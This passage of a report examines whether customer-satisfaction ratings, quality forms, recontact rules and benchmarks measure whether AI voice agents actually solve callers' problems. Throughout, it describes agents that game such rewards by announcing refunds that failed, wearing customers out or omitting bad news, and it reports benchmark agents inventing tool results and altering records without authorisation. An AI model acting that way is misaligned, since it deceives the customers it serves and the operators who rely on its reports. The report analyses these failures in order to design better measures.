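The conversations were written, so the results apply most directly to software that scores call transcripts. Software that hears the customer's voice might improve on a correlation of 0.36, but the results for frustrated patients suggest that a company shouldn't assume it will.

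### Who leaves a rating, and what it reflects

Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, also from Dimension Labs, studied 8,880 contacts with a global consumer-goods company, some of them chats with an automated assistant and others recorded calls with human staff. Only 537, or 6 percent, included a customer rating. With so few ratings, it matters which customers leave them.

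GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, read every transcript and estimated the customer's satisfaction. Its estimates averaged 3.62 for contacts with a rating and 2.91 for those without, which suggests that the survey mostly reached the happier customers. The paper's abstract gives 2.91 as the average for all contacts, but the average weighted by group size is about 2.95.

Both averages are the model's estimates, and Hong and Potteiger could check the model only on customers who had left a rating. They acknowledge assuming that it is also accurate for the unhappier majority who left none. The gap may also partly reflect a difference between channels, since at least 432 of the 537 ratings came from the chat window, while the unrated contacts also include phone calls. A gap in the same direction is still plausible, because the model also estimated that customers without a rating had to work harder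 to get help.

An agent trained only on rated calls would learn from a small group of unusually satisfied customers. Predicting ratings for everyone else doesn't remove the problem, because the predictor is trained on ratings from that same group.

Ratings also reflect some parts of a contact more than others. People's judgement of a past experience depends heavily on its most intense moment and on how it ended, which psychologists call the peak-end effect. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more pain in total.

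The cold-water effect may not apply to support calls, and neither Dimension Labs study measured it. If it does apply, a warm goodbye after twenty wasted minutes should raise the rating out of proportion to its length. Training on ratings would then reward an agent for concentrating on the ending. In the kettle customer's call, the ending is also when she hears that her money is on its way.

Automated scoring can also be designed to give more weight to the end of a contact. Hong and Potteiger instructed GPT-4.1 to weigh the end more heavily than the start, and to give a 4 or 5 when a customer begins angry and finishes with genuine thanks. This is sensible when the thanks follow a real solution. Webex's sentiment score also gives more weight to the end.

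### From satisfaction to a solved problem

Hong and Potteiger also had GPT-4.1 estimate separate scores for the customer's satisfaction with the agent and with the outcome. The two scores had a correlation of 0.84, so a company that rewarded only the outcome score might still be rewarding charm. Each score had a correlation of 0.64 with the customer's own overall rating.

One explanation is that contacts tend to go well or badly as a whole, because competent agents both solve problems and leave a good impression. That would support rewards based on satisfaction. The other is that a single model produced all the scores from a single transcript and made them consistent with each other. Hong and Potteiger say that their design can't fully separate the two explanations. A company therefore can't use two scores from the same model to determine whether its agent is merely pleasant.

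A small follow-up survey came closer to testing resolution, because customers reported whether their issue had been solved. Across 86 cases, GPT-4.1's outcome score correlated at 0.45 with their answers (likely range 0.26 to 0.60). But this compares a model's assessment of the conversation with the customer's opinion, and nobody checked either against the company's records.

The disagreements between GPT-4.1's estimates and customers' ratings are more informative than the averages. The researchers read all 83 chats in which the two differed by at least two points.

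In 39 of the 83, the model's estimate was too high. In 23 of those, the assistant was fluent and courteous, offered guidance, and closed politely without finishing what the customer had asked for. One customer wanted to know where to buy a product, and the assistant kept offering information about it. The model estimated the customer's satisfaction at 4, but the customer gave a 1. These customers knew they hadn't been helped, so here their ratings were a better measure than the automated estimates. A company that trained an agent on the estimates would reward it for sounding fluent and polite even when it didn't do what the customer asked.

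In the other 44 chats, the estimate was too low. In 29 of those, the customer gave a high rating even though the assistant hadn't resolved the problem by the end of the chat. One of these customers had applied for a free sample and heard nothing. The assistant passed the matter on, gave a case number and promised a response within two working days. The customer gave a rating of 5, while the estimate was 2.

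These 29 chats support two opposite conclusions about rewards based on ratings. On the hopeful side, the customers didn't mark an assistant down for failing to fix the problem on the spot. An honest reply such as "I can't do this here, but I've passed it on" can earn the top rating, so the ratings gap between good and bad news is smaller than in the refund example. If that is common, training on ratings gives an agent less reason to lie.

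However, the customers based those marks on a case number and a promise, before anyone had responded to the case. A voice agent could earn the same 5 by reading out a case number that nobody would follow up, and the rating would be recorded before the two working days were up. The study doesn't report what happened to the cases.

Research on human staff suggests that empathy alone doesn't earn high satisfaction. Marinova, Singh and Singh (2018), in *Frontline Problem-Solving Effectiveness*, analysed video recordings of staff dealing with customers' problems. Work on the problem satisfied customers more than displays of empathy did, and too much empathy could weaken the benefit of that work. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that a friendly tone hardly changed how people rated a chatbot's advice.

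If the result for face-to-face staff also held for voice agents, training an agent on satisfaction would push it towards solving problems, or at least towards seeming to. A customer at a service desk can watch someone search a screen, make a phone call and come back with two options. On the phone, "I'm just checking that with our payments team" sounds the same whether or not the agent is checking anything. The result may therefore hold for voice agents only where callers can tell whether the agent is doing the work or just saying so.

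### A quality form that counts "thanks"

Some companies try to avoid the weaknesses of ratings by having a language model fill in a quality form for every call. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, who work at Observe.AI, a company that sells this kind of software, published six groups of questions based on forms that contact centres use. One asks whether the agent resolved the customer's issue, and the form classes it as an objective question. It has two criteria:

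- The agent provides a resolution or a full explanation by the end of the call. The grader is told to focus on how the call closes.
- The customer acknowledges the resolution before the call ends, for example with "yes", "okay", "alright" or "thanks".

The kettle call would probably pass without any evidence from the payment system. The customer's thanks aren't enough by themselves, since the agent must also have offered a resolution. But the agent's false statement that everything is taken care of looks like a resolution, and the customer thanks the agent because she believes it.

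The acknowledgements are weak evidence that a customer was helped, even when the agent is honest. "Okay" can mean that the problem is solved, that the customer understands it won't be, or that she has given up. In the patients' calls, models reading a transcript missed nearly all the frustration in very short replies like this.

For another question on the form, graders judge whether the customer had a positive experience, regardless of whether the issue was resolved. Relief, gratitude, and a neutral tone with no complaint all count as positive. This is a reasonable way to assess a clerk who was kind about a problem that nobody could fix. Using it to train a voice agent would reward the agent for sounding helpful even when it didn't help, and the question about resolution would not reliably identify those cases.

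In a fairness study, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues changed one feature of a transcript at a time and counted how often the grader's yes-or-no answers changed. Altering only how emotionally the agent expressed itself changed 7.85 percent of the answers on average across 18 models, compared with 3.8 percent when they repeated the test with no alteration. Emotional wording therefore affects the grader's answers a little, but the figure counts changes in both directions, so it doesn't show that warmer agents score better.

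On the original transcripts, the models matched human annotators' answers 82 percent of the time. This agreement rate measures how well a model applies the form, but a grader could apply the form perfectly and still record the kettle customer's problem as solved.

### Why a good correlation can disappear in training

A strong correlation between satisfaction and a company's payment records can vanish once satisfaction becomes the reward, even if the company first checked it on thousands of past calls. The correlation in those calls depended partly on how the old agent behaved.

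In the earlier refund example, customers sound satisfied 90 percent of the time after good news and 20 percent of the time after bad news.

| | Agent reports truthfully | Agent always announces success |
|---|---|---|
| Customers refunded | 70% | 70% |
| Customers who sound satisfied | 69% | 90% |
| Correlation between the two | 0.69 | 0 |

When the agent is truthful, satisfaction is a good guide to whether the customer got her money, because her mood depends on accurate news about the refund. Once the agent announces success on every call, her mood no longer depends on the refund. The company's original analysis was correct, and customers react to good and bad news exactly as before, but their satisfaction reflected the refund only because the agent told them the truth about it.

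This problem is also hard to find in past calls. If the old agent gave a false assurance on one call in 1,000, a sample the size of Potteiger's 3,911 rated conversations would contain about four. A satisfaction predictor could give all four the highest score without noticeably affecting its overall correlation. Training an agent to maximize that score can then make false assurances common.

The goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned are a real example, since its reward model had closely tracked users' heart reactions across earlier versions.

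This also affects how a company should use the scores after training. Among Potteiger's rated conversations, those with an estimated satisfaction of 5 had an average customer rating of 4.7, and only about 3 percent had a low rating. Potteiger therefore advises support teams that they can safely skip conversations scored 5 when choosing which to review. That advice is reasonable for agents that haven't been trained on the score, but if an agent has been trained to reach 5, the calls in which it gave customers false assurances would be among those the team skips.

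To check that tone and ratings still show whether customers were helped, a company can measure the correlation again after every round of training, using the new agent's calls and including some of the highest-scoring ones. It has to judge whether a customer was helped from something the agent's words can't change, such as the payment log, or at least from something that shows up later, such as whether the customer gets back in touch. It should also look separately at calls on which a refund or booking failed. If customers on those calls begin to sound as satisfied as everyone else, the agent may have become much better at breaking bad news, or it may have stopped telling customers that their request failed.

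## Audits of whether callers' problems were solved

A company can check its payment records to see whether the kettle customer got her £40, but outsiders rarely can. Much of the public evidence on what callers received comes from government auditors, who have listened to recorded calls, asked test questions and recalculated the figures services publish about themselves. They mostly examined human staff and text chatbots, so we can learn more from their findings about the measures than about voice agents.

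### Test questions with known answers

Auditors called Canada's tax authority 167 times between February and May 2025 for the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). On each call they asked up to five general questions, none of which depended on a particular taxpayer's account. They also assessed a representative sample of 153 recorded calls from real callers.

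| Subject | Accurate answers on test calls | Accurate answers on real calls, general questions | Accurate answers on real calls, account questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

The test calls make the service look worse than it was for most callers. General questions made up only about 20 percent of the calls that staff answered, and some that real callers asked were easy, such as how to contact another part of the agency. But callers who asked about the tax rules may well have fared as badly as the auditors did.

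The agency's own figure for accuracy and call quality, based on evaluators' scores of recorded calls, had been above 87 percent since 2019. The auditors rechecked 51 of these evaluations. On individual taxes, the evaluators had passed 87 percent of calls as accurate and complete, but the auditors found 84 percent accurate and only 74 percent complete. On business taxes, the evaluators had passed every call, but the auditors found half of them incomplete.

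The evaluators were therefore fairly good at noticing wrong answers but often missed what staff had left out. An automated grader could easily have the same weakness, because nothing in a transcript marks a missing fact. CJME, a Canadian radio station, reports that the agency plans to automate part of its quality review. A model trained to match the existing evaluations would miss the same omissions.

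Employee evaluations also gave little weight to accuracy. Accuracy and completeness together made up 9 percent of the score, while average call length and keeping to the schedule made up 22.5 percent each. The agency spent over 130,000 hours on quality evaluations in 2024–25, but these led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training. The auditors found no sign that anyone corrected wrong information after an evaluator discovered that a caller had received it.

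The agency also reported that 77 percent of callers were satisfied. Its surveys covered less than 2 percent of answered calls and included nobody who had failed to reach a person. Complaints about the service rose by 145 percent between 2021–22 and 2024–25. Few callers complain, so the increase doesn't prove that the 77 percent figure was wrong, but it is a reason to want a second measure.

The auditors asked Charlie, the chatbot on the agency's website, six questions, and it answered two correctly. Other public AI tools answered five of the six correctly. According to CJME, Hogan, the Auditor General, compared Charlie's 33 percent favourably with staff's accuracy on personal taxes. But the six questions covered all three subjects, and staff were right more than half the time on the other two. Six questions are also far too few for a comparison, since two correct answers are consistent with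 a true accuracy of about 4 to 78 percent.

The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the findings in its statement to a parliamentary committee, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). It also said that a generative AI chatbot would soon draw on more than 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000. That widens the range of questions the chatbot can answer but doesn't show how many it answers correctly.

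A company could test a voice agent the same way, by calling it with questions whose answers are known. These calls can't show whether the agent completes a refund. To check that, the tester needs a real order and access to the records afterwards.

### What the IRS counts

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, introduced a voice bot for its collections service in January 2022. Since June 2022, a version that verifies callers' identities has let them set up instalment plans and make payments, so it can act for callers much as a voice agent does. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, reports these details in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), but it tested the collections service's chat applications and not its voice bots.

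The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers from within the IRS, asked the agency to measure whether its voice bots and chatbots resolve people's issues. In a reply included in Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the IRS pointed to its existing surveys, which ask whether the person was satisfied, whether the bot was easy to use and whether it helped with their issue. The Advocate's office objected that measuring satisfaction alone doesn't show why an interaction failed.

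The third survey question is more useful than the other two, but callers can't report a failure they don't know about. For instalment plans, the IRS could check its own accounts.

Asking for feedback is also no use if nobody reads it. The collections chatbot asked users whether its information had been helpful, then thanked those who answered and told them the IRS was collecting their feedback to improve its service. When TIGTA asked for the results, officials said they neither collected nor reviewed the responses. This false assurance was preprogrammed, so the chatbot had not learned it from a reward.

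The IRS had a resolution measure for live chats with human staff. At the end of each chat, the employee chose one of three codes:

- "Resolved or deflected" meant that the employee had satisfied the inquiry or had referred the taxpayer to another part of the IRS.
- "Disconnected" meant that one side had left or the connection had failed.
- "Referred to ACS" meant that the employee had told the taxpayer to ring the collections line.

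The first code covers both solved problems and some referrals. If a voice agent used it, telling the kettle customer to try the warranty department would count as resolving her call.

Even with this generous definition, TIGTA found that only 46 percent of live chats from February 2023 to December 2024 counted as resolved. TIGTA's total includes people who gave up before reaching an employee, whom the IRS didn't count. Without them, the share is 58 percent. Both percentages are uncertain because the system held 22,628 more codes than chats, and one report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once.

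The IRS's main measure for telephone calls was "level of service". According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS adds calls answered by staff to information messages, then divides that total by the same total plus calls lost in certain ways, such as busy signals, disconnections and callers hanging up in the queue. The usual figure covers only the Accounts Management lines, which handle matters such as refunds and notices.

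| Accounts Management lines, 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Level of service, filing season | about 87% |
| Level of service, full financial year | 60% |
| Share of all calls answered by staff, full financial year | about 27% |

The last row, 27 percent, is 19 million answered calls divided by 70 million received. Level of service excludes calls routed to automated responses and callers who hang up before joining a queue, according to *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season* (Bramwell, 2026). Some of those callers got what they needed from a recording, so 27 percent isn't a success rate either. But if a caller gives up on a voice bot, the call presumably drops out of the calculation and level of service doesn't fall.

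The level of service on these lines also varies with the time of year. TIGTA (2025) found that it ranged from 92 percent in January 2024 to 48 percent that June, while the IRS mainly publicised figures from the filing season. In the 2026 filing season, the level of service was 73 percent, and staff answered 21 percent of calls across all lines.

Aiming for a high level of service could create more unsolved problems. Staff on these lines couldn't process paper between calls, and they spent about 1.3 million hours waiting for calls in the 2025 financial year. Meanwhile, amended returns and letters piled up, and people rang to ask about them. The Taxpayer Advocate Service describes this as a loop in which answering more calls led to more calls. In 2026 the IRS lowered its target and moved staff to paperwork, which the Advocate says helped many taxpayers.

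In January 2026, the IRS replaced its "level of service" measure with a rate that also includes live chats. It then planned a broader measure for October that would add answered calls to closed paper cases and divide the total by everything received. The IRS calls the result the percentage of inquiries "resolved", although an answered call counts even if the caller's problem was not solved. The Advocate's office replied that the new measure must include whether the taxpayer's issue was resolved.

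Listening to calls shows more clearly whether callers were helped. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors reviewed 200 recorded calls from early 2025. They judged that 52 callers (26 percent) had not received quality service, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Dropped calls made up nearly half of these failures, ahead of long holds and wrong or incomplete information, according to the National Taxpayers Union, a campaign group.

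The IRS says it can't reliably tell whether the taxpayer, the employee or a technical fault ended a dropped call. The Advocate's office suggests letting callers sign up for the survey at the start of the call, so that they can still take it if the call drops. A company with a voice agent could do the same.

### A voice bot and 45 jobs

TIGTA also found that IRS officials had credited chatbots with reducing telephone demand but had no analysis to support the claim. An Australian bank made a similar claim about a voice bot and planned to cut jobs because of it.

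In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank argued that the technology made it easier and faster for customers to get help, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025). It estimated that the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

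The Finance Sector Union gave a very different account. Its members reported that calls were increasing, the bank was offering overtime, and team leaders had to answer phones. In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the union accuses the bank of refusing to be open about call volumes. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

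The bank reversed the decision in August. It confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs unnecessary, and it apologised to the staff. They could keep their jobs, move to another role or leave, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reports that calls had risen instead of falling, which matches the union's account.

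The bank admitted a mistake about staffing, but not that the voice bot had failed its customers. Both sides could have been partly right about the calls. The bot might have handled 2,000 calls a week while demand grew for an unrelated reason, or some of those callers might have rung back because the bot hadn't helped. If a company counts only calls kept away from staff, it records a saving from the first call, and the second looks like new demand.

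To tell these explanations apart, the bank would have to link each call to the same customer's later calls. None of these accounts includes data linking calls this way, so the case is weak evidence about how well the bot worked. It is better evidence that a large company can base decisions about jobs on a call-volume estimate it later withdraws.

### Customers' own reports and repeat calls

Linking calls in this way also lets researchers check whether customers' survey answers are meaningful. In *Estimating causal effects of customer satisfaction on downstream metrics*, Orellana, Magga and colleagues (2024) did this with calls about flight changes at LATAM, a South American airline, in the spring of 2023. After a call with a human employee, customers received a survey on whether the issue had been solved and how satisfied they were. The researchers then looked for another call within 24 hours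 from the same customer or from anyone linked through a shared phone number.

| Customer's answer | Called again within 24 hours | Did not call again | Share who called again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue resolved | 9,972 | 44,817 | 18% |
| Issue not resolved | 10,738 | 16,171 | 40% |

Customers who reported a resolution were 22 percentage points less likely to call again, and ordinary regression gives the same figure. But this comparison could mislead, because a forgiving customer may both answer "resolved" and put up with an unsolved problem instead of calling again.

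The researchers therefore relied on callers being unable to choose who answers. Within any 20-minute period, which employee takes a call is close to random. The researchers scored each employee by other customers' survey answers and found that callers who happened to get a higher-scoring employee were less likely to call back. From this, they estimate that changing a customer's answer from "not resolved" to "resolved" lowers the chance of another call within 24 hours by 66 percentage points.

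The paper's results table shows that reported resolution reduces repeat calls and that the two results, 68 and 21, are in percentage points. The introduction gives them as percentages and reverses the direction, as if a problem becoming unresolved led to fewer calls.

The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. An effect of 66 points can't apply to everyone, because only 40 percent of customers with an unresolved issue called again, and solving all their problems could lower that rate by at most 40 points. The estimate may apply only to callers whose survey answer depended on which employee they got. Better employees may also prevent repeat calls in ways the survey question doesn't capture, such as explaining what will happen next.

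An employee's score from other customers predicts whether a given customer calls back. This wouldn't happen if the answers reflected only the customers' character or mood before the call. Companies can therefore learn something about what the employee did by asking customers directly whether their problem was solved.

But the study can't separate solving a problem from convincing the customer that it is solved. A customer who is falsely assured tends to answer "yes" on the survey and not call the next day, which would strengthen the link between the two measures.

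The estimated effect of satisfaction on repeat calls shrank over time. Raising a customer's rating from 0 to 5 lowered the chance of another call by 69 percentage points within a day but by 56 points within a week. This would happen if customers later discovered that assurances were false, but also if they called back with new queries, and part of the difference may be chance.

Orellana and colleagues found no significant effect of satisfaction on formal claims. Their estimate for claims within 28 days was a fall of 1.5 points, with a likely range from a fall of 4.7 to a rise of 1.8. This is too imprecise to show that satisfied customers had as many serious problems as dissatisfied ones. However, the only evidence for a benefit comes from repeat calls.

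A company could use the timing of repeat calls to look for false assurances. If one version of its voice agent has fewer repeat calls than another after a day but more after two weeks, some customers who spoke to that version probably found out later that what it told them was untrue. The comparison only works if calls are randomly assigned to the two versions, as they are in an A/B test.

### When silence counts as success

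Sixty percent of the airline customers with an unresolved issue did not call again within a day. A rule that counts an issue as resolved if the customer doesn't call back within a day would be wrong about all of them. This effect is easiest to see when money depends on the rule.

Suppose a vendor charges £1 for each call its voice agent resolves, and the contract counts a call as resolved if the customer doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours. Suppose also that customers ring back at the same rates as the airline's did.

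| What the agent does on 100 calls | Problems solved | Customers who ring back within a day | Vendor's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every problem | 100 | 18 | £82 |
| Solves half | 50 | 29 | £71 |
| Solves none and is honest about it | 0 | 40 | £60 |
| Solves none and gives false assurances | 0 | 5 (assumed) | £95 |

The vendor earns only 22p more for solving a problem than for leaving it unsolved. It earns 35p more if the agent leaves the problem unsolved but persuades the customer that it is solved. The 5 in the last row is a guess. At the other rates in the table, the dishonest agent earns more than the agent that solves everything if fewer than 18 of its 100 customers ring back within a day. That seems likely for refunds that take a week to arrive.

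These rates come from one airline's human staff and assume that customers correctly reported whether their issue was resolved. The rates would differ at another business, but the incentive remains as long as many dissatisfied customers stay silent.

The rule also misclassifies customers whom nobody has deceived. The kettle customer might explain her problem three times, get three irrelevant answers, hang up and throw the kettle away. She would make no further request, so the vendor would count her call as resolved and bill for it. If the vendor then trained its agent on resolved calls, hers would be used as an example of good service. From enough such calls, the agent could learn to wear customers out until they give up.

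A stricter contract could pay the vendor only when the customer confirms that her problem is solved. This would exclude calls where customers hang up in frustration, but not those where they believe a false assurance. Paying only when the payment system shows a refund would exclude both. However, the vendor would then earn nothing when the agent correctly refuses a refund, so the contract would need a separate rule for those calls.

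### Customers who never ring back

A company's own recontact statistics can also miss customers whose problems weren't solved. Besides giving up, such a customer may email, use the chat window, go to a shop, ask her bank to reverse the payment or buy her next kettle elsewhere. If the company counts only repeat calls, all of these cases look like successes.

Some of the gaps are easy to close. Orellana and colleagues grouped customers who shared a phone number, which let them use about 10 percent more calls and catch people who called back from a relative's phone. A company can link emails, chats and shop visits in the same way, and can count chargebacks and closed accounts as further contacts. It should also check what the second call was about. In the airline's data, 18 percent of customers who reported a resolution called again within a day, and some of them probably just had another question.

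Companies can also reduce repeat calls by making it harder to get through. In an earlier audit, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that the tax agency had met a target for answering calls quickly by blocking many calls. In 2024–25, the agency sent about 8.6 million calls to its automated service without offering the option of speaking to a person. If a company counts only repeat calls that staff answer, a long queue makes its voice agent look better. Counting every attempt, including abandoned calls, avoids this.

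A voice agent trained to prevent repeat calls might learn to delay them instead. If only calls within seven days count as repeats, telling customers to allow ten working days before getting in touch moves most of their complaints outside the window. The advice may be correct, which makes it hard to object to on any single call. Setting the window by the type of request would help. For a refund, for example, the count could start on the day the refund is due.

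Even a well-designed recontact measure can't show why customers didn't get back in touch, so a company has to ask some of them. A call centre could ring people back, as the fundraising firm did in Nagin and colleagues' experiment. It could take a random sample of these customers, including some who hung up early, check what its systems did for them, and ring those whose records don't show whether the problem was solved. Simulated calls make it easier to compare an agent's claims with a database, but they can't show how many real customers gave up.

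## Tests and training rewards that check the outcome

Bogavelli and colleagues score a simulated call by comparing the database after the call with a correct version prepared beforehand, rather than by asking the caller. Their benchmark, EVA-Bench, has 213 scenarios covering airline customer service, human resources in healthcare, and IT support.

A language model with a synthetic voice plays the caller. Each scenario gives it a goal, a personality and rules for every choice it might face. The scenario also includes a database that the agent's tools can read and change. In runs of four systems, the researchers had to repeat 12 percent of the calls because the simulated caller made a mistake, most often hanging up too early.

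### How a simulated call passes

Suppose a passenger wants an earlier flight. (This scenario combines several of the benchmark's own examples.) Her instructions are to accept a flight that costs less than $200 extra and to decline anything dearer. Only one flight qualifies, so only one final database is correct. The agent has to check who she is, find the flight, tell her the price, get her agreement and change the booking. Six checks then decide whether it passed:

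| Check | Who or what judges | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Final database | A program | Exact match with the correct one |
| Faithfulness to the rules, the tool results and the caller's requests | Claude Opus 4.6 | No violation that could really affect the caller |
| Codes, dates and amounts spoken correctly | Gemini 3 Flash, from the audio | An average of at least 0.95 across the agent's turns |
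| Timing of replies | A program | An average of at least 0.8 |
| Progress without repetition | GPT-5.2 | At least 2 out of 3 |
| Brevity | GPT-5.2 | An average of at least 2 out of 3 |

The first three checks make up the accuracy result, and the last three make up the experience result. A call has to pass all three checks in a group, so quick replies can't compensate for a wrong booking.

"Experience" here means timing, progress and brevity, not the caller's mood, so an agent gains nothing by calming the caller with a false assurance. In some scenarios the correct outcome is one the caller doesn't want, such as when a caller presses for compensation they aren't entitled to and the agent has to refuse.

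In a case like the kettle call, the database check can't distinguish an honest agent from one that falsely announces "you're all set." If a refund request fails through no fault of the agent, the correct final database contains no refund, so both agents pass. Only the faithfulness judge can distinguish them, by comparing what the agent said with the error message. The simulated tools in EVA-Bench don't reproduce how live systems fail, so a company worried about false assurances should add scenarios in which a valid request returns an error.

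On 63 test calls, the faithfulness judge agreed with two linguists at least as well as the linguists agreed with each other. But the linguists had seen written assessments from the judge and two other models, which may have raised the agreement.

### What the benchmarks found

In the results from May 2026, none of the 12 systems exceeded 50 percent on both accuracy and experience. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5, a speech-to-speech model, came closest, with 47 percent on accuracy and 57 percent on experience. A cascade built around GPT-5.4 had the best accuracy, 50 percent, but less than 1 percent of its calls met the standard for experience. The cascade took more than five seconds on average to reply when it had to use a tool. Speed explains most of the gap in experience between the two designs, so the result doesn't mean that accurate agents are unpleasant to talk to.

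GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the database in the correct state on 74 percent of calls, but it failed another accuracy check on more than a third of those. Its speech was almost always correct, so the faithfulness judge must have failed it on most of these calls. If a company rewarded the agent only for the final state of the database, these calls would all receive the full reward, including any in which the agent changed a booking without asking first.

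A single test run can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed 71 percent of the scenarios on accuracy at least once in five attempts, but the estimated chance of passing all five was only 28 percent. An agent that passes a scenario 80 percent of the time will pass it five times in a row 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). A company should therefore repeat its failed-refund scenario many times before relying on the result.

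Newer models do better. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *A Frontend-Backend Architecture for Tool Calls in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, report that GPT-Realtime-2 scored 59 for accuracy and 76 for experience on the same benchmark. These figures equal plain averages of the component scores, so a high score on one check can offset a low score on another. They don't show that the model passed every check on more than half its calls.

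Another, earlier benchmark, *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026), tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. It checked the final database and whether the agent had told the caller what it should. The voice agents completed 31 to 51 percent of the tasks in clean audio and 26 to 38 percent with noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85 percent.

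By 30 October 2026, the benchmark's leaderboard showed OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 completing 84.7 percent of English tasks, according to *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper doesn't give the audio conditions, so the comparison with March is rough, but the best voice agents have clearly improved a lot. GPT-Live-1 still fails about 15 percent of tasks, and on those calls an agent could give a false assurance.

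### Announcing results that don't exist

Across all the systems in EVA-Bench, the faithfulness judge found at least one policy violation in 61 percent of calls. Common violations were changing records without the caller's authorisation and inventing policies. The failure analysis doesn't separately count agents that falsely claimed to have taken an action.

He and colleagues found something similar in current commercial agents. Their simulated callers made five requests and then changed them while the tools were still running, for example by adding a sixth. After such changes, Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live repeatedly made up results for other requests, sometimes before the tools had finished. The researchers noticed this while reviewing recordings and don't report how often it happened. Grok's setup held back every result until all the tools had finished, which may have made the problem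 worse.

An agent can also mislead a caller by leaving something out. In another part of the study, the caller interrupted a five-item report to ask a question. All five agents answered the question, but four of them then left out between 40 and 80 percent of the items on average, while GPT Live 1.0 left out 7 percent. If one of the missing items were "your refund failed", the caller could hang up satisfied without having heard anything false.

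An agent can therefore make false claims or omit information even when it has no known reward for satisfying customers. A company that plans to train on satisfaction should first measure how often its agent does either, or it won't be able to tell whether the training made them more frequent.

### Rewarding claims that the evidence supports

Rewarding an agent only for completed refunds doesn't encourage it to be honest when a refund fails. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that can encourage this honesty, because it compares each reply with the evidence the agent looked up.

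Their agent answers written questions about a company's referral bonuses. It can read customer records and the programme's rules, but it can't change anything. The researchers had thousands of past replies from human staff to train it on. However, staff could see records that the agent couldn't, and in a sample of their replies, the agent's sources didn't fully support about a quarter of the 8,680 factual claims. An agent trained to imitate those replies would learn to make claims it couldn't check, so the researchers used only the supported claims as training targets.

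The reward is

min(1, p × (0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2pq) × w

where:

- p is how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports the claims in its reply;
- c is how much of the staff's supported information the reply covers, with a lower limit on the credit if it misses what the customer needs;
- q is the share of the relevant sections of the rules that the agent looked up;
- w reduces the reward for broken rules and for replies that are malformed or take too long to generate.

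All four run from 0 to 1. If an agent looked up everything relevant and broke no rules, a fully supported reply that covers half the information earns 0.65 + 0.2 = 0.85. A reply that covers everything but whose claims are only half supported earns 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

In the kettle call, the payment system's error message contradicts "That's all taken care of", so p would be low. "The refund didn't go through, and I've passed it to our payments team" could earn full marks for p if the agent had passed it on.

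The researchers reached this formula after several others had failed. They tested each version on 500 conversations, and a language model judged the replies:

| What the reward measured | Answers with unsupported, distorted or rule-breaking content | Responses that addressed the customer's need |
|---|---|---|
| Support for claims only | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Coverage of supported information only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
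| A balance of support and coverage | 32.5% | 68.3% |
| The same balance, plus looking things up and following rules | 17.2% | 59.1% |
| Support, staff's style and the customer's need, plus looking things up and following rules | 23.5% | 72.4% |
| Final version | 8.6% | 71.5% |

When the reward counted only whether claims were supported, the agent could avoid mistakes by giving short, evasive replies. If only coverage of the correct facts counted, it lost nothing by adding invented ones. With a balance of the two, the agent nearly stopped consulting the rules and could answer from memorised patterns, so the researchers added a bonus for looking things up. Doubling that bonus led to more errors, perhaps because replies could then reach the maximum reward with weaker evidence.

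The version rewarded for matching staff's style is the most relevant to satisfaction scores. A language model, using the staff's best answers as a guide, rated its replies better than the final version's 74 percent of the time, excluding ties. But with real customers, the style-trained version closed 79 percent of conversations without human help, compared with 84 percent for the final version.

The final version also had a drawback. The model addressed the customer's need in 89 percent of its responses before training but in only 71.5 percent afterward. Before training, however, 69 percent of its answers contained unsupported, distorted or rule-breaking content.

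### Fewer errors, similar satisfaction

Stoianov and colleagues work at T-Tech, which built and uses the agent, so this is a company's account of its own system, but it includes a large live test. For eight days, the company randomly assigned customers to the new agent or to its existing bot, which followed a fixed set of scripts. Each handled about 17,500 conversations.

| | Existing bot | New agent |
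|---|---|---|
| Reviewed conversations with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Closed without human help | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer made contact again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Average CSAT | 4.45 | 4.38 |

Errors fell by almost two thirds, while customer satisfaction ratings (CSAT) fell only slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. A company choosing between the two systems on CSAT would have seen no reason to switch. Trained reviewers, who didn't know which system they were judging, found the errors in a sample of 747 conversations. Only about one customer in ten left a rating.

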